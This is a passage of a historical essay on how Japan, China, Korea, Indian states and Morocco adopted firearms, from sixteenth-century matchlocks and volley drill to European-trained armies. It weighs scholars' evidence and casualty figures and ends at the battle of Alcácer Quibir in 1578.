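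The result of the battle doesn't show which account is right, because different ways of organising the gunners could produce the same rate of fire. Suppose reloading takes a minute. Three men taking turns at a gap in the fence can fire one shot every twenty seconds, and so can one marksman with three loaders and four guns. Three gunners each shooting when ready would also fire the same number of balls over a few minutes. Volleys would have prevented long gaps between shots, but the fence made such gaps less dangerous by holding horsemen back while the gunners reloaded.

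Noordam reports that some scholars now doubt the organised volleys at Nagashino, though he considers it clear that Japanese forces used the technique before 1600. Conlan dates the first surviving lists that group soldiers into units by weapon to 1575. Japanese gunners were therefore becoming organised at about this time, but the lists do not show whether they fired in volleys. Both sides at Nagashino valued guns. In 1567 the previous head of the Takeda had reportedly ordered his commanders to cut the number of spears and give guns to their most capable men.

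### Counting wounds

The casualty lists Conlan studied are a better measure of mass use than any chronicle. After a fight, Japanese warriors sent their commander a list of their dead and wounded to claim rewards, and these lists often name the weapon. He found 94 lists from 1467 to 1600, with 1,208 wounds. The earliest wounds that a list explicitly attributes to *teppō* date from late 1563, about twenty years after the Portuguese landed, when one force wounded 33 opponents with guns and only six with arrows. Wounds from guns and arrows compare as follows in the periods for which Conlan gives figures; the numbers for 1600 come from his percentages.

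| Period | Gun wounds | Arrow wounds | Guns' share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1560s | 88 | 64 | 58% |
| 1570s | 17 | 8 | 68% |
| 1580s | 19 | 16 | 54% |
| 1600 | About 132 | About 33 | 80% |

Conlan concludes that guns did not displace bows until 1600 and that at first they had only slightly better range and penetration. But in his figures guns caused more wounds than arrows in every period in the table, so they may have displaced bows earlier. The samples are small. More than a third of the gun wounds from the 1560s came from a single fight, the next two decades together have only sixty wounds, and the figures for 1600 come from one document. Nearly all the reports also come from western Japan, so they are not evidence of how quickly the east adopted guns.

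Wounds are also an imperfect guide to the number of men with guns. Archers shoot much faster than gunners, so an army with equal numbers of bows and guns might inflict more arrow wounds. The lists may also leave out some of the gun's effect, because the example that Conlan prints does not give causes of death.

Conlan goes further, arguing that guns did not change the nature of battle. In his view, Nobunaga could have won control of central Japan without them. He points to the temple of Negoroji, whose marksmen could not stop Nobunaga's successor, Toyotomi Hideyoshi, from burning most of it in 1585. But its 300 gunners faced the strongest army in Japan, so their defeat is a poor test of the weapon. It supports a narrower claim, that guns could not make up for a lack of men and supplies. In 1600 pikes still caused almost a third of all recorded wounds.

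### Did Japan give up the gun?

Tokugawa Ieyasu won the civil wars in 1600, and his family ruled as shoguns until the 1860s. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Perrin argued that Japan had mastered firearms and then chose to return to the sword. He had some evidence for this. Many samurai, the hereditary warriors, disliked a weapon that a peasant could learn quickly. In 1607 the government ordered gunsmiths to move to Nagahama, near Kunitomo, and to get its approval for every order, although Sakai's gunsmiths were exempt. When Dutch traders gave the shogun a dozen flintlock pistols in 1636, he had no interest in copying them.

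The Tokugawa government controlled guns but did not abolish them. Lords stored them in castle armouries, samurai used them for hunting and target practice, and about 200 gunsmiths were still working near the end of Tokugawa rule. The historian David Howell argues that for many people the gun became a farm tool for scaring off animals. A matchlock was impractical for self-defence because the owner had to light a cord before he could fire.

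Perrin was right that development nearly stopped. The Japanese began experimenting with flintlocks only in 1828 and imported Dutch ones in the 1840s, about 140 years after the flintlock became standard in Europe. Peace is the simplest explanation, since after the early seventeenth century the shoguns had no enemy whose better muskets could threaten them. But peace cannot explain every such delay, because the Ottomans also took about ninety years to adopt the flintlock while fighting major wars.

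This lag did Japan little harm for two centuries, but it began to matter after American warships arrived in 1853, when Western weapons were already improving quickly. The shogunate ordered 40,000 French breech-loading rifles in 1867. The first Japanese-made service rifle did not enter use until 1880, whereas a sword maker had copied the matchlock in about two years with some help.

### The four steps

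The Japanese first used guns in war in 1468, if the "fire spear" in Kyoto was a true gun. They were making their own matchlocks by about 1545. The earliest firm evidence of matchlocks in battle is from 1563, though soldiers had probably used them before then. Matchlocks came into mass use between the 1570s and the 1590s, thirty to fifty years after the first Portuguese guns arrived, whereas the Janissaries took about 150 years. The comparison somewhat favors Japan, because the Ottomans began with much cruder weapons, while the Japanese could copy a gun that others had spent generations improving.

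It is harder to judge whether Japanese armies could match European ones in battle, because Japan fought no war against a European power in this period. In the 1590s its armies had many good matchlocks and veteran soldiers to use them, but in Korea after 1592 they fought other Asian armies. By the 1840s, matchlocks were far behind the weapons of any Western force.

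## How did China and Korea take up foreign guns?

Chinese workshops were copying Japan's new guns within a few years, but Korea, which lies closer to Japan, still had almost none when a Japanese army invaded in 1592. Under the Ming dynasty (1368–1644), the Chinese adopted improved foreign versions of their own invention, the gun: Portuguese breech-loading cannon in the 1520s, matchlocks in the 1540s and long European muzzle-loaders in the 1620s.

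### Breech-loaders from the Portuguese

Portuguese ships reached southern China in the 1510s. Relations soon broke down, and Chinese fleets fought the Portuguese near Canton in 1521 and 1522. According to the historian Tonio Andrade, whose findings Gunn (2024) summarises, Portuguese artillery was markedly superior in 1521. A year later Chinese artillery did major damage to the Portuguese ships, and Andrade concludes that any remaining gap was much smaller. A sea fight also depends on numbers, wind and surprise, so some of the improvement may have come from Chinese commanders knowing what to expect.

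The evidence that the Chinese copied the guns quickly is firmer. They called the Portuguese breech-loader *folangji*, from their word for "Franks". Officials recruited Chinese men who had worked for the Portuguese and knew how to cast the guns and mix the powder, and the Chinese fleet captured some guns in 1522. State workshops were making copies within two or three years and larger versions by 1529. Noordam (2021) writes that the Chinese adopted both the breech-loader and a Portuguese muzzle-loader "immediately and enthusiastically".

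The breech-loader suited the Ming, who already faced Mongol horsemen able to cover the last stretch of ground before a gunner had reloaded. Kenneth Chase, whose 2003 history of firearms Noordam discusses at length, argues that the Chinese therefore tried to make each weapon fire faster, by loading it at the breech or putting several barrels on one stock. He says they did this instead of drilling infantry to shoot in turn, but Qi Jiguang's manuals make that claim hard to accept.

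### Matchlocks by land and by sea

The first matchlocks to reach China may have come overland from the Ottoman Empire. Zhao Shizhen, a Ming official who published an illustrated manual on firearms in 1598, had heard from his grandfather that Turfan, an oasis state in Central Asia, seized neighbouring Hami and that a Chinese relief army failed because the Turfan troops had borrowed powerful Ottoman guns. *The Korean Snap Matchlock* (Kang 2022) dates this war to 1473–93. Other historians connect the guns with fighting over Hami in 1513–24, which fits better with Kang's own statement that matchlocks reached China's western border in the early sixteenth century. The date remains uncertain because Zhao recorded the story second-hand, several generations later.

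The Ming did not adopt these guns widely, even though Kang finds that the war was well known among officials. The relief army had encountered the guns only in enemy hands, far from the main workshops, and there is no sign that it brought back anyone who could make them.

In 1548 Zhu Wan, the governor of Zhejiang province, attacked the smugglers' island of Shuangyu. A Ming commander captured and questioned a "barbarian chief who was good at guns", whom Kang identifies as Shinshiro, a retainer whose lord in southern Japan had acquired Portuguese guns through smugglers. Shinshiro explained how to make them, and the commander's son took the method to Beijing, where the imperial workshops produced muskets by the thousand. Some muskets had reached China before 1543, but Kang thinks the Chinese mastered this type of lock only with Shinshiro's help. One man had likewise supplied the missing technique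 for the screwed barrel on Tanegashima. The method of making the guns had therefore passed from the Portuguese to Japan and on to China in about five years.

In 1555 Ming soldiers fired matchlocks at pirates from the walls of Nanjing, and in 1558 the state arsenals reportedly made a first batch of 10,000. But the matchlock never became the main infantry weapon. Between 1618 and 1622 the Ministry of Works reported making 6,425 muskets, 42,800 bows (nearly seven per musket), and almost 100,000 swords and polearms. These figures leave out older stocks, but the dynasty was rearming for a major war and still ordered mostly bows and blades.

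### Qi Jiguang's drill

The general Qi Jiguang (1528–88) fought the coastal pirates in the 1550s and published a training manual, the *Ji xiao xin shu*, in 1560. He told his gunners to hold their fire until the enemy was about a hundred paces away, then shoot in layers on a signal. The manual appeared 34 years before the Dutch letter describing the countermarch.

There is no sign that Qi got the idea from Europeans, and the Chinese had a much older model in their use of crossbows, which are also slow to load. Noordam describes a battle in 756 in which a general divided 1,000 crossbowmen into four groups that shot at rebel cavalry in turn. Two texts from the same century prescribe three rotating ranks, one shooting while the other two load.

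Andrade believes Qi inherited an unbroken tradition of drill going back to the Warring States period (475–221 BCE), whereas Europeans had to recover theirs from Greek and Roman books. Noordam is less sure that the tradition was unbroken. A Chinese military encyclopaedia of 1044 presented crossbow volleys as new, and its compilers were apparently unaware that an earlier dynasty had used them. Another scholar thinks the compilers did know. If Noordam is right, Chinese officers worked out volley fire more than once, which makes it more plausible that other armies could do so too.

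The two historians also disagree about what prompted the technique. Andrade says Qi adapted it to fight pirates, who fought on foot. Noordam thinks the main cause was the need to fight cavalry. He finds that soldiers were firing handguns in volleys by the fifteenth century, and firing continuously from behind wagons by the early sixteenth. This counts against Chase, who argued that states on the edge of the steppe had little reason to develop such infantry tactics. It also qualifies the view that the Ming used guns only selectively against nomads. Qi later commanded on the northern frontier, where he combined wagons, breech-loaders and matchlocks.

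Europeans may have used handgun volleys earlier than the Dutch letter suggests. Noordam thinks Spanish troops did so in 1522 at La Bicocca, in Italy, where four ranks behind a rampart stood to fire and knelt to reload. Even if they did, Qi's manual is good evidence that an army could develop drill for guns without European teachers. It is weaker evidence of how his men fought, because a manual records what a general wanted his men to do.

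### Long cannon and Kong Youde's defection

In the 1610s the Manchus, a people living north-east of the Great Wall, united under Nurhaci and went to war with the Ming. After they destroyed a large Ming force at Sarhu in 1619, several Ming officials looked for better artillery. They wanted the long, thick-walled European muzzle-loader, which threw a heavier ball farther than the breech-loader. The Chinese called it the "red barbarian cannon", after the Dutch. Officials got some of these guns from Macao, the Portuguese settlement near Canton, and salvaged others from wrecked European ships. Chinese founders were casting copies before the end of the 1620s, and Jesuit missionaries later helped.

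In early 1626 Nurhaci attacked the fortified town of Ningyuan, whose defenders had mounted about a dozen of the new guns on its walls. They drove him off with heavy losses, in the first serious defeat of his war against the Ming. Strong walls and a determined commander also helped the defenders, but the Manchus soon wanted similar guns.

The Manchus got European-style cannon from Chinese craftsmen and soldiers. In 1631 Chinese founders working for Nurhaci's successor, Hong Taiji, cast the first Manchu copies, and his army used them that year to besiege the Ming fortress of Dalinghe. The Manchus still had few experienced gunners. The Ming had assembled some of their best gunners at Dengzhou, a port in Shandong, where Portuguese instructors were training them. When the governor there sent troops under an officer named Kong Youde to relieve Dalinghe, the men ran short of supplies, mutinied and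 turned back. In early 1632 they captured Dengzhou and its artillery. A government army besieged them there, and in 1633 Kong escaped by sea and joined the Manchus with cannon, gunners and more than ten thousand followers.

Five years after facing these guns at Ningyuan, the Manchus were casting their own. After seven, they had a trained artillery corps, and the Ming had paid for most of its training. The Ming still had plenty of good cannon after 1633, but the Manchus could now batter down walls too.

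### Korea before the invasion of 1592

Joseon Korea (1392–1897) also had a long history with gunpowder. According to *Was There a Military Revolution in Late Joseon Korea?* (Kim and Yun 2025), Koreans fired guns at Japanese pirates in the late fourteenth century, but then concentrated on cannon for ships and fortresses.

The Korean court had several chances to copy the matchlock. Kang lists a Chinese castaway who taught the government arsenal to make a gun that fired metal pellets in 1545, two Japanese experts who demonstrated intricate guns in 1554 and 1555, and a pirate ship carrying similar weapons that coastal guards captured in the early 1570s. In 1589 the court received a pair of guns from the Japanese island of Tsushima. Historians still disagree about whether the earlier guns were matchlocks because the descriptions are vague. Kang thinks Koreans had encountered the matchlock by 1589,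 partly because the arsenal had started making guns that resembled it. One type had roughly the proportions of a matchlock barrel, and another, from 1587, was cast in bronze with the eight-sided shape of a forged iron barrel.

Korean metal casters seem to have copied the new guns using the skills they already had. Unlike Japan, Korea had a single government and no major war, so it was under little pressure to train men in a new craft.

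That changed when the Japanese landed in 1592. Resistance collapsed quickly, and by the middle of the year the king had fled to the Chinese border, according to Weapons and Warfare's *Japanese Invasions of Korea* (2017). The matchlock was only part of the reason, because the invaders were veterans of a long civil war and Korea relied on peasant conscripts. Korea's earlier work on cannon helped its warships beat Japanese fleets that same year.

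### A Korean musket corps

During the war the court founded the Military Training Agency, a corps of full-time, salaried soldiers centred on musketeers. Kim and Yun describe it as a response to Qi Jiguang's manual, which instructors from Ming China helped Koreans to apply. Korean smiths worked from captured guns, and Chinese and Japanese experts taught them in new workshops. Kang finds that new trades developed around this work, including those of locksmith and "screwsmith".

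The gun's firing mechanism is evidence of the route it took to Korea. In a snap matchlock, a spring drives the burning cord into the pan when the gunner pulls the trigger, whereas in the more common European design a weak spring holds the cord away from the pan until he squeezes the trigger. European armies dropped the snap matchlock after the mid-sixteenth century because the other design was simpler and cheaper, but by then the Portuguese had carried the snap matchlock to Asia. Kang traces it from Bohemia through Lisbon, Goa, Malacca and Japan to Korea, where it stayed in use until the nineteenth century.

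Korean musket drill came from China. Weapons and Warfare quotes a Korean manual of 1607 in which a squad of musketeers fires in five volleys of two men or ten volleys of one. In a manual of 1649, musketeers wait until the enemy is within a hundred paces, then fire at the sound of a horn, either all together or in five volleys.

The new corps did badly in its first big test abroad. In 1619 Korea sent about 13,000 men, several thousand of them musketeers, to help the Ming in the Sarhu campaign. By the usual account, Manchu horsemen reached the musketeers before they could reload, which volley fire was meant to prevent, and the survivors surrendered. The Manchus later invaded Korea and forced the king to submit in 1637. Under the peace treaty, Korea could not build fortresses without Manchu permission.

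Korean musketeers next fought abroad on the side of the Manchus, who now ruled China as the Qing dynasty and asked for help against Russian Cossacks on the Amur river in 1654 and 1658. Kang (2014) explains in *Big heads and buddhist demons* that the Cossacks had better firearms and good river transport, and had met little resistance in Siberia before reaching the Amur. The Koreans helped drive them back and earned the nickname "Big Heads".

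### Did Koreans fire in volleys?

Andrade, Kang and Cooper (2014), in *A Korean Military Revolution?*, compare seventeenth-century Korean manuals with European ones and find striking parallels. Both required strict discipline, firing in sequence and signals by drum. They think the Amur expeditions showed that the method worked in battle. In his own article, Kang adds that the government raised military spending, paid its soldiers and by 1708 had replaced archers with musketeers in its units. He accepts that the change was largely limited to muskets.

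The claims about manuals and weapons are well supported. Kim and Yun, who are sceptical of the larger argument, report that scholars in Korea and abroad agree on the rapid switch from bows to muskets and on the new training. They doubt that the Amur expeditions can prove much, because only about 200 Koreans took part and they fought mostly from boats or around river forts, where ranks had little room to take turns firing. The surviving sources do not make clear whether they fired in volleys.

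Korean musketeers also appear to have relied on marksmanship. Kim and Yun summarise work by Kim Yeong-joon, who found that the army taught men to aim with the gun against the cheek and rewarded good shots. Against Manchu cavalry, musketeers sometimes gave up volleys and fired individually from cover. Smoothbore guns were too inaccurate for this to work at long range, but a man behind a wall could wait until his target was close.

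Kim and Yun treat Korea's unusually high share of musketeers as a sign of inexperience, since European armies of the time still mixed muskets with pikes and cavalry. This seems too harsh, because by their own account Korea planned to fight from mountain fortresses, where walls could protect musketeers in place of pikes. Their point about money is stronger. Korea kept using muskets, but the government could not afford to keep most of the men in its enlarged musketeer units as full-time professionals. Outside the Military Training Agency, it went back to soldiers who served in rotation while other men paid for their upkeep.

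### The four steps

For China, the first two steps refer to foreign designs, because it already had guns of its own.

| | First use | Own manufacture | Mass use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ming China | Breech-loaders, 1520s; matchlocks, by 1555; long cannon, by 1626 | Breech-loaders, about 1524; matchlocks, soon after 1548; long cannon, 1620s | Breech-loaders, later sixteenth century; matchlocks, only in part |
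| Manchus | Long cannon, 1631 | 1631, by Chinese founders | Siege artillery, after 1633; bows remained the main hand weapon |
| Korea | Matchlocks, 1590s | 1590s, with Chinese and Japanese help | Seventeenth century |

If Andrade is right, the Ming came close to matching the Europeans in battle at sea in 1522, but the evidence comes from one short campaign. The Manchus had matched the Ming in siege guns by the early 1640s. In 1685 they forced the Russian garrison at Albazin, on the Amur, to surrender, though they greatly outnumbered it. Qing gunnery did not stagnate until after about 1760. Korea never fought a major European army in this period, and it lost both its large campaigns against the Manchus.

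Korea's lag in manufacturing guns regularly was about half a century if counted from the castaway's gun of 1545, but only a few years if counted from the Japanese landing. In those few years, Korea had an enemy in the country and both Chinese and Japanese experts to teach gunmaking.

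## How far did Indian states depend on foreign gunners and officers?

Indian states depended on foreign gunners and officers for much longer than they depended on foreign weapons. Their rulers were still hiring foreign gunners more than two centuries after Indian workshops began making guns, and from the 1780s some put European officers in charge of whole armies. Japanese and Korean smiths, by contrast, needed foreign teachers for only a few years.

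### Guns before the Mughals

Guns reached India before Babur, the Central Asian prince who founded the Mughal Empire in 1526. The historian Iqtidar Alam Khan has done the most to correct older textbooks that credit Babur with bringing them. His *Gunpowder and firearms* (2004) traces how gunpowder arrived from China in the thirteenth century and European firearms in the late fifteenth.

In between, Indian armies had a cruder artillery. *Introduction of Gun And Gun Powder in India* (2021), a post on the historian Syed Ali Nadeem Rezavi's blog, summarises Khan's evidence. A fifteenth-century chronicle from Malwa, in central India, describes besiegers breaking walls with rough stones from a catapult and round balls from another weapon. Khan reasons that the balls had to be round because they passed through a barrel. This is suggestive, though catapult crews sometimes used rounded stones too.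 A manuscript painted near Agra in the early sixteenth century is better evidence, because it shows two small cannon on a rampart, so an artist working far from the sea knew what cannon looked like.

Better guns came by sea. After the Portuguese defeated a Muslim fleet off Gujarat in 1509, Turkish survivors settled in Goa, where merchants paid for works to make iron and copper guns. Goa then belonged to Bijapur, a sultanate on the Deccan plateau of southern India. The Portuguese captured the town in 1510. *‘Kiss My Foot,’ Said the King* (Eaton 2009) cites a letter in which their governor, Albuquerque, reported that Goa's craftsmen made better iron guns than Germany did. Albuquerque had reason to exaggerate the value of his conquest, but he had clearly found a working gun industry. Further south, the ruler of Calicut had Portuguese prisoners cast bronze cannon for him. They were among the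 many Europeans who ended up in Indian service.

Turkish and Portuguese influence remained visible in the guns. According to Indian History Collective, some places between India and China used Ottoman-style gunlocks, which it attributes to Turkish alliances, while others used Portuguese ones.

Eaton and Wagoner (2014), in *Warfare on the Deccan Plateau, 1450-1600*, find that cannon appeared in the Deccan before anywhere else in India. In 1520 Bijapur fought the southern kingdom of Vijayanagara for the fortress of Raichur, and lost despite having superior firepower and about fifty Portuguese soldiers. By one Portuguese account, Vijayanagara captured 400 heavy cannon. Portuguese marksmen also helped Vijayanagara in the siege, shooting defenders who had grown careless because nobody had ever fired handguns at them before. A few skilled foreigners were therefore useful to both sides. The Deccan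 sultanates kept working on their artillery, and ThePrint, an Indian news site, credits that artillery with their victory over Vijayanagara in 1565.

### Carts, guns and archers at Panipat

In April 1526 Babur fought Ibrahim Lodi, the sultan of Delhi, at Panipat, north of Delhi. Babur had perhaps 10,000 men and put Ibrahim's army at 100,000, which is probably an exaggeration.

Babur planned to make the larger army attack on a narrow front. The town protected his right, and ditches and cut branches protected his left. His men tied 700 carts together across the front with rawhide ropes and set up five or six wooden shields between each pair. Matchlock men stood behind the shields. Babur left gaps at intervals, each wide enough for 100 to 200 horsemen to ride out. On each wing he placed a party of mounted archers to ride round the enemy and attack from behind.

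Babur called the line of carts Ottoman, and his master gunner, Ustad Ali Quli, may have seen the Ottomans use one against the Persians at Chaldiran in 1514. The name of Babur's other gunner, Mustafa Rumi, indicates that he came from Ottoman lands. The method, originally Hungarian, reached northern India in about eighty years, probably through a few specialists who knew it.

When Lodi's men saw the defences they hesitated, and the ranks behind pushed into them. The archers closed in from the rear while the two gunners fired from the centre. By noon Lodi and thousands of his men were dead.

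Historians disagree about what won the battle. In *Factors for Babur's Success in Indian Campaigns* (2021), Rezavi argues that guns were decisive because Babur's plan protected them as well as a fortress wall would. He thinks northern Indians knew about cannon but had not met handguns in open battle. When Babur attacked the fort of Bajaur, in the north-west, in 1519, the defenders mocked the noise of his matchlocks until the gunners had shot at least seven men. Charney, in *Military Technology and Mughal Warfare in the South Asian Context*, credits firearms and mounted archers together. History Today's *Panipat* notes that Babur praised his cannon but put much emphasis on his archers.

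The archers probably did most of the killing. Babur never says how many cannon he had, and he may have had only a few. Rezavi estimates that a heavy cannon took almost half an hour to fire. The fighting lasted from early morning to noon, so each one could have fired only about ten times. Matchlocks and light cannon fired faster, but Babur writes much more about arrows than about shot. The guns and carts still mattered because they stopped a charge that could have overrun such a small army.

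Lodi's weakness also makes Panipat a poor test of firearms. Rezavi describes a kingdom short of silver and full of rebellious nobles, one of whom had invited Babur to invade.

### Mughal workshops and hired gunners

Indian rulers soon made cannon in large numbers. Sher Shah, an Afghan who drove Babur's son out of India in 1540, besieged the fortress of Raisen in 1543. He requisitioned all the copper in the market and his soldiers' cooking pots to make cannon on the spot. Khan's *Nature of Gunpowder Artillery in India during the Sixteenth Century* (1999) cites this episode and a report that some guns made for Sher Shah's son needed a thousand or more men to drag them. Fifty of the son's large cannon were still at Agra in about 1572.

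By then Babur's grandson Akbar (1556–1605) ruled most of northern India. His courtier Abu'l Fazl claimed that only the Ottoman lands had more artillery. A courtier could be expected to boast, but Khan argues that the claim should be taken seriously, because artillery helped Akbar conquer territory and control his nobles.

Abu'l Fazl also described how Akbar's smiths made handguns. Earlier smiths had joined the edges of a flattened sheet of iron, and the barrels tended to burst at the seam. Akbar's men twisted the iron and overlapped the edges before welding them. They also used a cow-driven machine that cleaned sixteen barrels at once, which suggests they made guns in large numbers. The historian Irfan Habib estimated that the Mughal army had at least 25,000 matchlocks in use at any time.

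The workshops' one serious weakness was that they could cast bronze but not large iron guns. Cast iron had made European cannon much cheaper. Habib blamed weak bellows, which could not make a furnace hot enough. Another historian added poor furnace clay and the use of charcoal, but charcoal cannot be the main reason, because European ironfounders burned it too. Indian smiths instead made iron cannon by welding bars and hoops together, which took much more labour. Gunpowder was a smaller problem, because India had plenty of saltpetre, above all in Bihar.

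The Mughals kept hiring foreigners to aim and command their guns. Ottoman gunners were the most sought after in the early sixteenth century, and one, known as Rumi Khan, left the sultan of Gujarat in 1535 to serve Babur's son. Portuguese gunners followed, and then Dutch, English, French and Italian ones. Niccolò Manucci, a Venetian who served a Mughal prince as a gunner in the 1650s, wrote that Europeans only had to aim the cannon, because Indian crews moved and loaded them.

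The wages of European gunners give an idea of how much the Mughals needed them. François Bernier, a French doctor at the Mughal court in the 1660s, wrote that some still earned 200 rupees a month, but new recruits got only 32. He said the higher rate dated from a time when the Mughals knew less about artillery. More Europeans may also have been looking for work, but a fall in pay of more than four-fifths suggests that their skills had become much easier to replace.

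Although the Mughals could replace foreign gunners, Khan (2004) finds that their firearms were growing obsolete from the middle of the seventeenth century, and points to failures against the Persians at Qandahar in 1652–53 and Karnal in 1739. Over the same period, muskets spread among Indian peasants, some of whom rebelled, and guns became too easy to get for the government to keep them to itself.

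### Sindhia's battalions

In the mid-eighteenth century, the French and British trading companies began to drill Indian infantry in the European style, with flintlocks and bayonets. Their victories persuaded several Indian rulers to train their own infantry this way. Mahadji Sindhia was a leading chief of the Marathas, a group of allied powers from western India who had fought mainly on horseback. In 1784 he hired Benoît de Boigne, a soldier from Savoy who had served in the French and Russian armies.

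De Boigne began Sindhia's force with two battalions. By 1790 he had about ten, which won two major battles against other Indian armies that year. When he left in the mid-1790s, he had three brigades, each of roughly 8,000 or 9,000 men. Some accounts give him nearly 100,000 men, which is far too many for his regular battalions. Sindhia had an effective force within about six years and a large one within about ten. De Boigne could work fast because he hired experienced officers and recruited from parts of northern India that already supplied soldiers to the British. A Scot named Sangster ran an arsenal at Agra, where Indian workmen made muskets and cannon.

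Under Sindhia's successor, this army fought the British East India Company in 1803. At Assaye, in the Deccan, Arthur Wellesley (later Duke of Wellington) led about 4,500 men against a much larger Maratha army. He won and captured nearly a hundred guns, but lost more than a third of the men he had in action, compared with about a quarter at Waterloo twelve years later.

When war broke out, the Company offered to pay British officers who left Sindhia's service, and many accepted. His senior commander, a Frenchman named Perron, surrendered to the British within weeks. Anthony Pohlmann, a Hanoverian, still led Sindhia's regular infantry at Assaye, but with fewer Europeans under him. At Laswari that November, other battalions of Sindhia's fought on with hardly any European officers and inflicted more than 800 casualties. The British commander, Lord Lake, wrote that the result would have been extremely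 doubtful if French officers had led these battalions.

Lake's testimony suggests that Indian soldiers and junior officers could fight well without Europeans beside them. It also suggests that Sindhia's army lost many of its commanders when it most needed them, because he had given the senior posts to foreigners and trained few Indians to replace them.

### The army of the Punjab

Ranjit Singh, the Sikh ruler of the Punjab in north-west India, built his army more slowly and relied less on Europeans. The Sikh forces he inherited were almost entirely cavalry. From about 1805 he raised regular infantry, trained by deserters from the Company's army. Two veterans of Napoleon's armies, the Frenchman Jean-François Allard and the Italian Jean-Baptiste Ventura, arrived in 1822. They trained a model force of about 5,500 men on French lines, while the rest of the regular army remained under Punjabi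 command.

Estimates of the Sikh army's regulars by 1838–39 range from 35,000 to 60,000. Workshops in Lahore and other towns made their cannon and muskets. A historian in Parrott and Ágoston's volume rates the muskets at least equal to British ones.

Ranjit Singh died in 1839. Allard had died a few months earlier, and Ventura and most of the other senior Europeans left by 1843, during a violent struggle over the succession. Almost none remained when war with the Company began in December 1845. The Sikh army still came close to winning at Ferozeshah that month. After the first day the British were short of ammunition and feared defeat. A fresh Sikh army arrived the next day, but its commander, Tej Singh, withdrew after a brief exchange of fire. The Company won the war at Sobraon in February 1846.

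British casualty returns give a rough measure of how hard these armies were to beat:

| Battle | British and Company troops in action | Casualties | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assaye, 1803 | About 4,500 | About 1,600 | 35% |
| Ferozeshah, 1845 | About 18,000 | About 2,400 | 13% |
| Sobraon, 1846 | About 20,000 | About 2,400 | 12% |

The percentages are better evidence of how well the defenders fought than of their chances of winning. In all three battles British generals chose to attack strong lines of cannon head-on, and more patient commanders might have lost fewer men.

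### Why did they still lose?

Neither the Marathas in 1803 nor the Sikhs in 1845–46 lost because their muskets were bad. The loss of European officers is a good explanation for the Maratha defeat but a weaker one for the Sikh defeat, because the Punjab had had years to replace the officers and its gunners fought extremely well.

Political divisions probably did more harm in the Punjab. After 1839 the soldiers elected committees that bargained over pay and helped install and bring down governments. Some leaders at court feared their own army more than they feared the British. Both senior commanders, Tej Singh and Lal Singh, have been suspected of wanting the army to lose, and Lal Singh was in touch with a British agent when the war began. The evidence of outright treachery is circumstantial, but Tej Singh's withdrawal at Ferozeshah is hard to explain on military grounds.

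Both armies had also added European-style infantry to their older cavalry without getting the two to fight together. At Assaye, tens of thousands of Maratha cavalry did little while Wellesley's men broke the Maratha infantry. The Company's stronger finances also let it replace its losses and keep fighting.

### The four steps

Indian armies probably first used cannon in the mid-fifteenth century, and they were making crude ones by 1500 at the latest. They were probably using handguns by the 1510s, and Goa's smiths were making good ones by about 1510 with Turkish help. Matchlocks came into mass use under Akbar, within about eighty years of the first handguns, although cavalry remained the most important part of the Mughal army. Sindhia took up European-style infantry about 85 years after the flintlock became standard in Europe.

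Sindhia's and Ranjit Singh's infantry and artillery nearly matched the Company's in battle, but their armies as a whole did not. De Boigne's battalions took about ten years to build, and the Company destroyed them in less than five months. Ranjit Singh's army took more than thirty years to build and lost its first war with the Company in less than three months.

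## What did Morocco's gunpowder army achieve against Songhay?

Morocco, like the Indian states, relied heavily on foreigners to handle its guns. In 1591 it sent a small army of these foreigners across the Sahara and defeated Songhay, the largest empire in West Africa, whose soldiers had almost no firearms. The campaign is a test of how much a fairly recent adopter of firearms could gain by using them against a power that had not adopted them.

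### Guns gained and lost in the fifteenth century

The first cannon known to have been in Moroccan hands was a bombard that the Portuguese listed among their loot when they captured the port of Ceuta in 1415 (Cook 1993, *Warfare and Firearms in Fifteenth Century Morocco, 1400-1492*). Four years later the sultan attacked Ceuta with two bombards and gunners from Granada, the last Muslim state in Spain. In 1458 the Portuguese took another port, Qsar es-Seghir, and the Moroccans besieged it with at least 32 guns. They dug dummy positions to mislead the garrison and used crossbowmen to protect the gun crews. A Portuguese chronicler counted 1,595 shots from guns and other siege engines over more than eight weeks. Each gun therefore fired no more than about once a day on average, which helps explain why the town held out.

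After that, Moroccan guns almost disappear from the records for thirty years. In 1471 Muhammad al-Shaykh al-Wattas, who was still fighting rebels for control of Fez, had one cannon with him when he tried to save the port of Arzila from a Portuguese force of about 30,000. Portuguese writers provide most of the evidence, so the gap could partly reflect what interested them. But a Moroccan court poet who celebrated the dynasty's guns in later campaigns mentions none at a siege in 1489, which suggests the shortage was real.

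According to Cook, Morocco had no foundry and got nearly all its guns from Granada or by capture. After 1458 Morocco and Granada both fell into civil war, the old iron guns wore out, and Portuguese patrols searched ships for weapons. Because Morocco had started using guns without making its own, its use of them could decline.

Morocco recovered with the help of refugees. Many of the Muslims and Jews who left Granada around its fall in 1492 had fought with guns or knew how to make them, and they sold their skills to both the sultan and his rivals. Firearms also reached the Dra'a valley, in the far south, where the traveller Leo Africanus found local chiefs fighting one another with arquebuses. Morocco's first foundry appeared only in the 1530s, more than a century after the Portuguese captured that first bombard, whereas Japanese smiths, who had better models and a visiting teacher, needed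 about two years to make their own guns.

### The Saadians and the battle of Alcácer Quibir

The Saadians, a family from southern Morocco who claimed descent from the Prophet Muhammad, came to power during this recovery. In 1541 they used artillery to take the Portuguese fortress at Agadir, and Portugal soon abandoned most of its other Moroccan towns. In 1554 they overthrew the dynasty at Fez. The Ottomans had advanced through Algeria to Morocco's eastern border, and the Saadians had to be wary of them but also borrowed from them. Saadian mounted arquebusiers, for example, had an Ottoman name, *sipahi*. England later sold Morocco arms in exchange for saltpetre.

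Cook calls Morocco's sixteenth century a "prolonged military revolution". In *Cuando los españoles conquistaron* (first printed in 1935), García Gómez gives more weight to religion, arguing that the Saadians' descent from the Prophet let them unite people divided by tribal loyalties. The two explanations are compatible, since the Saadians needed many followers to pay for guns and keep what they captured.

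In 1576 Abd al-Malik, a Saadian prince with Ottoman backing, overthrew his nephew, who appealed to King Sebastian of Portugal for help. According to EBSCO's *Battle of Ksar el-Kebir*, Sebastian invaded with around 20,000 men, including German, Spanish and Italian mercenaries. On 4 August 1578 the Moroccans destroyed this army at Alcácer Quibir in northern Morocco. Sebastian, the deposed nephew and Abd al-Malik, who was already ill, all died. Abd al-Malik's younger brother Ahmad became sultan on the battlefield and took the name al-Mansur, "the Victorious".

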